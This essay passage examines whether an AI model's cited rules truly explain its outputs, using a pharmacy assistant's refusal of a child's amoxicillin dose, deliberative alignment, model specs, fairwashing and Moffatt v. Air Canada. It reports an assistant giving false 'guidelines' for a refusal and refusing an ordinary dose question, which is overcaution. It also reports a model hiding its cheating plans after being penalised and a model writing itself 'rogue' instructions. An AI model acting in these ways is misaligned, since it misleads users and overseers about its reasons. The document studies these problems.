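The stricter demand, that a model's stated reasoning reflect its true reasoning, is close to faithfulness. A rule can't give a model the ability to meet that demand. The model that described carrying a digit had no evident intention to mislead, but its account was false. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

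### Four roles a norm can play

A norm can enter into the explanation of an output in four ways:

- It caused the output. The developer may have trained the model on the rule, or someone may have put it in the model's instructions.
- It justifies the output, because the output complies with the rule and the rule is a good one.
- The model cites it.
- It sets the standard that the explanation itself has to meet.

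A developer's norm can be a cause, a justification or a standard without being the other two. For example, a rule can cause a model to refuse without appearing in its output, and a rule that had no effect can still appear there.

A model can learn a rule in training well enough to recite it. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages from a document describing its values before Anthropic had published it. The passages weren't in the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The recitation shows that the model had learned the text, but not that the text governs what the model does.

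An instruction can also be in a model's input without any visible effect. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* reports that a model, while summarising its progress on a coding task, added an instruction to itself saying that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and didn't answer to corporations or governments. The model then went back to the task, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour. Someone who used that instruction to explain the model's next lines of code would probably be wrong.

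### A refused dose

Suppose a father writes to a pharmacy's assistant, "How much amoxicillin should my daughter have? I'm scared of an overdose." The assistant declines and says its guidelines don't allow it to give doses of prescription medicines for children. There are at least four possibilities:

- The developer has this rule, and it caused the refusal.
- The developer has this rule, but something else caused the refusal, such as the word "overdose", which the model has learned to treat as a sign of self-harm.
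- The pharmacy told the assistant not to give doses, and that instruction caused the refusal.
- Neither the developer nor the pharmacy has such a rule, and the assistant made it up.

The pharmacy could realistically give this instruction. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI promised easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encouraged businesses using its models to do the same. ChatGPT might therefore give the father an answer that the pharmacy's assistant, running on the same model, would not.

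A tester can check whether the rule or the word was the cause by sending requests where the two would lead to different results.

| Request | If the rule is the cause | If the word "overdose" is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Child's dose of amoxicillin, with "overdose" | Refuses | Refuses |
| Child's dose of amoxicillin, without "overdose" | Refuses | Answers |
| Adult's dose of vitamin C, with "overdose" | Answers | Refuses |

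The tester should send each request many times, in fresh conversations, because a model's answers vary. Each pair of possibilities needs its own test.

| Possibilities to separate | Test |
|---|---|
| Developer's rule, or another cause although the rule exists | Vary the request as above, and see whether refusals follow the rule |
| Developer's rule, or pharmacy's instruction | Delete the pharmacy's instruction and ask again |
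| Developer's rule, or no such rule | Search all the developer's rules, including unpublished ones |
| Another cause although the rule exists, or pharmacy's instruction | Delete the instruction, then restore it and remove the suspected word |
| Another cause although the rule exists, or no such rule | Search the developer's rules, since the model may behave identically in both cases |
| Pharmacy's instruction, or no such rule | Read everything the pharmacy adds to the model's input |

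When two causes are each enough to produce an output, these tests can make one of them wrongly seem irrelevant. Suppose the assistant refuses 98 times in 100 with the pharmacy's instruction in place, and 97 times in 100 after the tester deletes it. A copy of the model that the developer had never trained on the rule might refuse 96 times in 100 with the instruction and only 5 times without it. Then either the rule or the instruction would have stopped the father from getting an answer, and he ought to hear about both.

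Refusals that match the limits of the developer's written rule also don't prove that the rule caused the model to draw the line there. The model may have learned where to draw it from pharmacists' replies in its training texts. Only a comparison with a copy trained without the rule could settle this, and only the developer can train that copy. The answer matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the developer is responsible for the refusal, but it may not matter to the father, who can predict the assistant's answers either way.

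The father can reword his question, but he can't delete the pharmacy's instruction or read the unpublished rules. Knowing the cause would still help him, because he could try another service if it was the pharmacy's instruction, or leave out the word "overdose" if it was that. A false reference to "guidelines" would hide both options from him.

### A robot built to cite its rules

One way to avoid false citations is to build the agent and its explanations from the same rules. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It has a rule against leaving with anything it hasn't bought and a weaker rule to leave with everything the person wants.

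The robot counts how often each possible plan would break each rule. Where rules have equal priority, it minimises

cost = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i and cᵢ is the number of violations. Rules of different priority can't be traded, so here it first minimises theft and only then counts what it has left behind.

| Plan | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
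| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Take both, pay for one | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses. If someone asks why it didn't leave with everything, it constructs a plan for doing so, finds that the plan involves stealing, and replies that this would have broken a more important rule. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, it replies that buying the watch would have been no worse. People who compared these explanations with simpler versions found the robot easier to understand with these, and had more trust in its ability to follow norms.

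The explanations are faithful only on Kasenberg and colleagues' assumption that the robot has computed the best plan under its rules. They therefore leave out the case in which an alternative would have been better. If a programming error made the robot choose badly, its explanations would still describe its choice as at least as good as any other. The assumption is reasonable for a small planner whose code people can check. Nobody can make it about a language model, because training leaves no separate list of rules from which the output follows.

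### Training a model to reason about its rules

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to bring language models closer to this in *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), which describes how the company trained its early reasoning models. The method had roughly these steps:

1. Give a model a request together with the relevant safety rules, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to the rules before it answers.
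2. Keep the examples that a second model, which also has the rules, grades highly.
3. Delete the rules from the requests, and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules unaided.
4. Train it further by rewarding good answers. The grader sees the rules and the answer, but not the chain of thought.

A model trained in this way may write in its chain of thought that policy forbids a request, and then refuse. The rule has probably affected the output through training, and perhaps again through the sentence that recalls it. But the training examples also taught the model that refusals refer to policy, so it could have learned to refuse and to cite the policy as two separate habits. To check, researchers could edit the recalled rule so that it permits the request, and see whether the model then answers. Lanham and colleagues' experiments with altered chains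 of thought suggest that the result would vary with the kind of request.

The grader in step 4 doesn't see the chain of thought because rewarding reasoning that looks good would teach the model to produce it, whether or not it was faithful. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat learned to cheat without writing about them. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had let the reward depend on the chain of thought in about 8% of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. So a developer can break the right policy by accident, and outsiders depend on the developer to find out and tell them.

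The constitution's requirement about true reasoning is hard to enforce for the same reason, since a grader who reads the chain of thought can reward only plausibility. A reward based on interventions, such as Li and colleagues' measurements of the effect of removing a hint, is less prone to this problem, but it covers only the questions researchers have thought to measure.

### How much the written rules settle

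In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether written rules give a clear answer when values conflict. They generated over 300,000 scenarios where a model has to put one value ahead of another, and collected responses from twelve leading models. They then looked for scenarios where the models disagreed sharply, and checked OpenAI's models against the company's Model Spec.

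Violations of the Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed strongly as in those where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to principles that contradict each other, wording that allows several interpretations, and rules too coarse to distinguish a better response from a worse one.

Disagreement could have other causes. The twelve models come from several companies with different aims, so two of them may disagree about a scenario that the Spec settles. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary requests. But people are most likely to want an explanation in hard cases like these, where the rules help least. Zhang and colleagues also used AI models to judge compliance, and these judges agreed with one another only moderately. If judges with the text in front of them can't agree on whether a response complies,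 a model's claim that it followed its guidelines doesn't tell a user much.

OpenAI reports that, on a set of its own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. If an output complies with a rule, the rule's existence is some evidence that it explains the output, but these compliance rates are too low to assume that it does.

### Whether conformity to a developer's norm is enough

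Judging explanations by the developer's published rules has several advantages. Anyone can look up a rule, unlike a model's activations. Because the rule predates the output, the developer can't have invented it to suit the case. The same rule applies to other users, so they can compare how the assistant treated them. A user who dislikes the rule also knows whom to complain to.

The case depends on the published rules being the ones in force. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* worries that a company could publish an admirable Spec for its public models and give its internal ones different rules. OpenAI also revised the Spec in August 2026 and again in October, when it let users override the rules on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. An explanation that cites the Spec should therefore give the edition.

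Vagueness is a more serious difficulty. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already settle their answers, so they don't teach anyone what to do in hard cases. With enough broad values to choose from, a model could defend opposite outputs. It could give the father a dose because that respects his ability to act for himself, or refuse because that minimises harm. Citing either value would be true to the Spec but would not explain why the other was outweighed. The father would need to know which rule took priority and what about his request gave it priority.

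The father may have good reason to reject a rule even if it is clear and the model followed it faithfully. He may think that withholding a dose printed on the bottle's label protects the pharmacy and not his daughter. The developer's norm then explains the refusal without justifying it to him. To justify it, someone has to defend the rule, for instance by showing how often parents who get a dose from an assistant make mistakes because the dose depends on the child's weight. The lender's 30% limit likewise explained the decision to the loan applicant without justifying it.

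Checking an output against the developer's rules shows only whether the assistant behaved as the developer intended. That may be all an engineer looking for faults needs. It resolves much less for the people affected, because they had no part in writing the rules and may want to challenge them.

### When the developer chooses the explanation

A developer that writes the rules, trains the model, hides the chain of thought and tests for compliance also has an interest in the result. OpenAI cites competition as one reason for hiding the chain of thought. Its rules sometimes work against its own interest. According to Clubic, ChatGPT is not allowed to push a free user who is short of money towards a paid subscription when the free version meets their needs. But only OpenAI can check thoroughly whether the model follows these rules.

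In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues show how far a company could take this. They imagine a company that has to explain an opaque, unfair model. Their program searches many short lists of rules that imitate the model and picks one that closely matches its decisions but looks fairer. They found such lists using real data on incomes and reoffending, and the company could present one as the way its model works.

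Suppose a model assesses 50 men and 50 women, and approves 30 men and 15 women. A simple set of rules approves only 27 of those men, and the same 15 women plus 3 others. The rules make the model look fairer than it is, even though they agree with it on 94 of the 100 people and so seem to explain it faithfully. All six mismatches narrow the gap between men's and women's approval rates, from 30 percentage points (60% against 30%) to 18 (54% against 36%).

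Here the firm has chosen which six people the explanation is false for. When a firm chooses a convenient reference applicant instead, every number can still be true of the model. A higher requirement for agreement would limit the firm's ability to choose who is misdescribed, but wouldn't remove it. It is better for an auditor to measure the gap in the original model's decisions, because the firm's choice of explanation can't affect them.

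A developer could do something similar with rules written in words. It could cite the most attractive rule that fits a refusal, such as one about safety, when a rule about legal liability had more influence. The refusal complies with both rules, so checking for compliance would not reveal the problem. To rule this out, the developer would have to let someone else choose the altered requests and run the tests.

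### Whether a firm must stand by what its model says

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

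In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

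Even if a firm publishes its assistant's guidelines, it can't assume that users will check what the assistant says about them against the text. If the assistant's account differs from the text, the firm has misinformed its users, however easy the text was to find.

The analogy is limited. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy, and anyone could compare its statement with the policy page. If an assistant misstates why it refused to give a dose, its claim is about what caused its own output, and the father can't run the tests needed to disprove it. Moffatt also had to show that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result, whereas the father might have phoned a doctor and lost nothing. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and it compensated Moffatt for negligent misinformation without ruling that a company must act on every reason its software gives.

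The loan applicant would have a stronger analogy if the lender's assistant had told her that a longer credit history would get her the loan, and she had then paid for a credit card for three years to build one. If the lender refused her again because of her postcode, she could point to the assistant's statement and the fees she paid because of it. The court could award her those fees without deciding whether a model has reasons. She still wouldn't get the loan unless the lender had promised to treat the stated reason as binding. Peters thinks people take on that kind of commitment when they state their own reasons.
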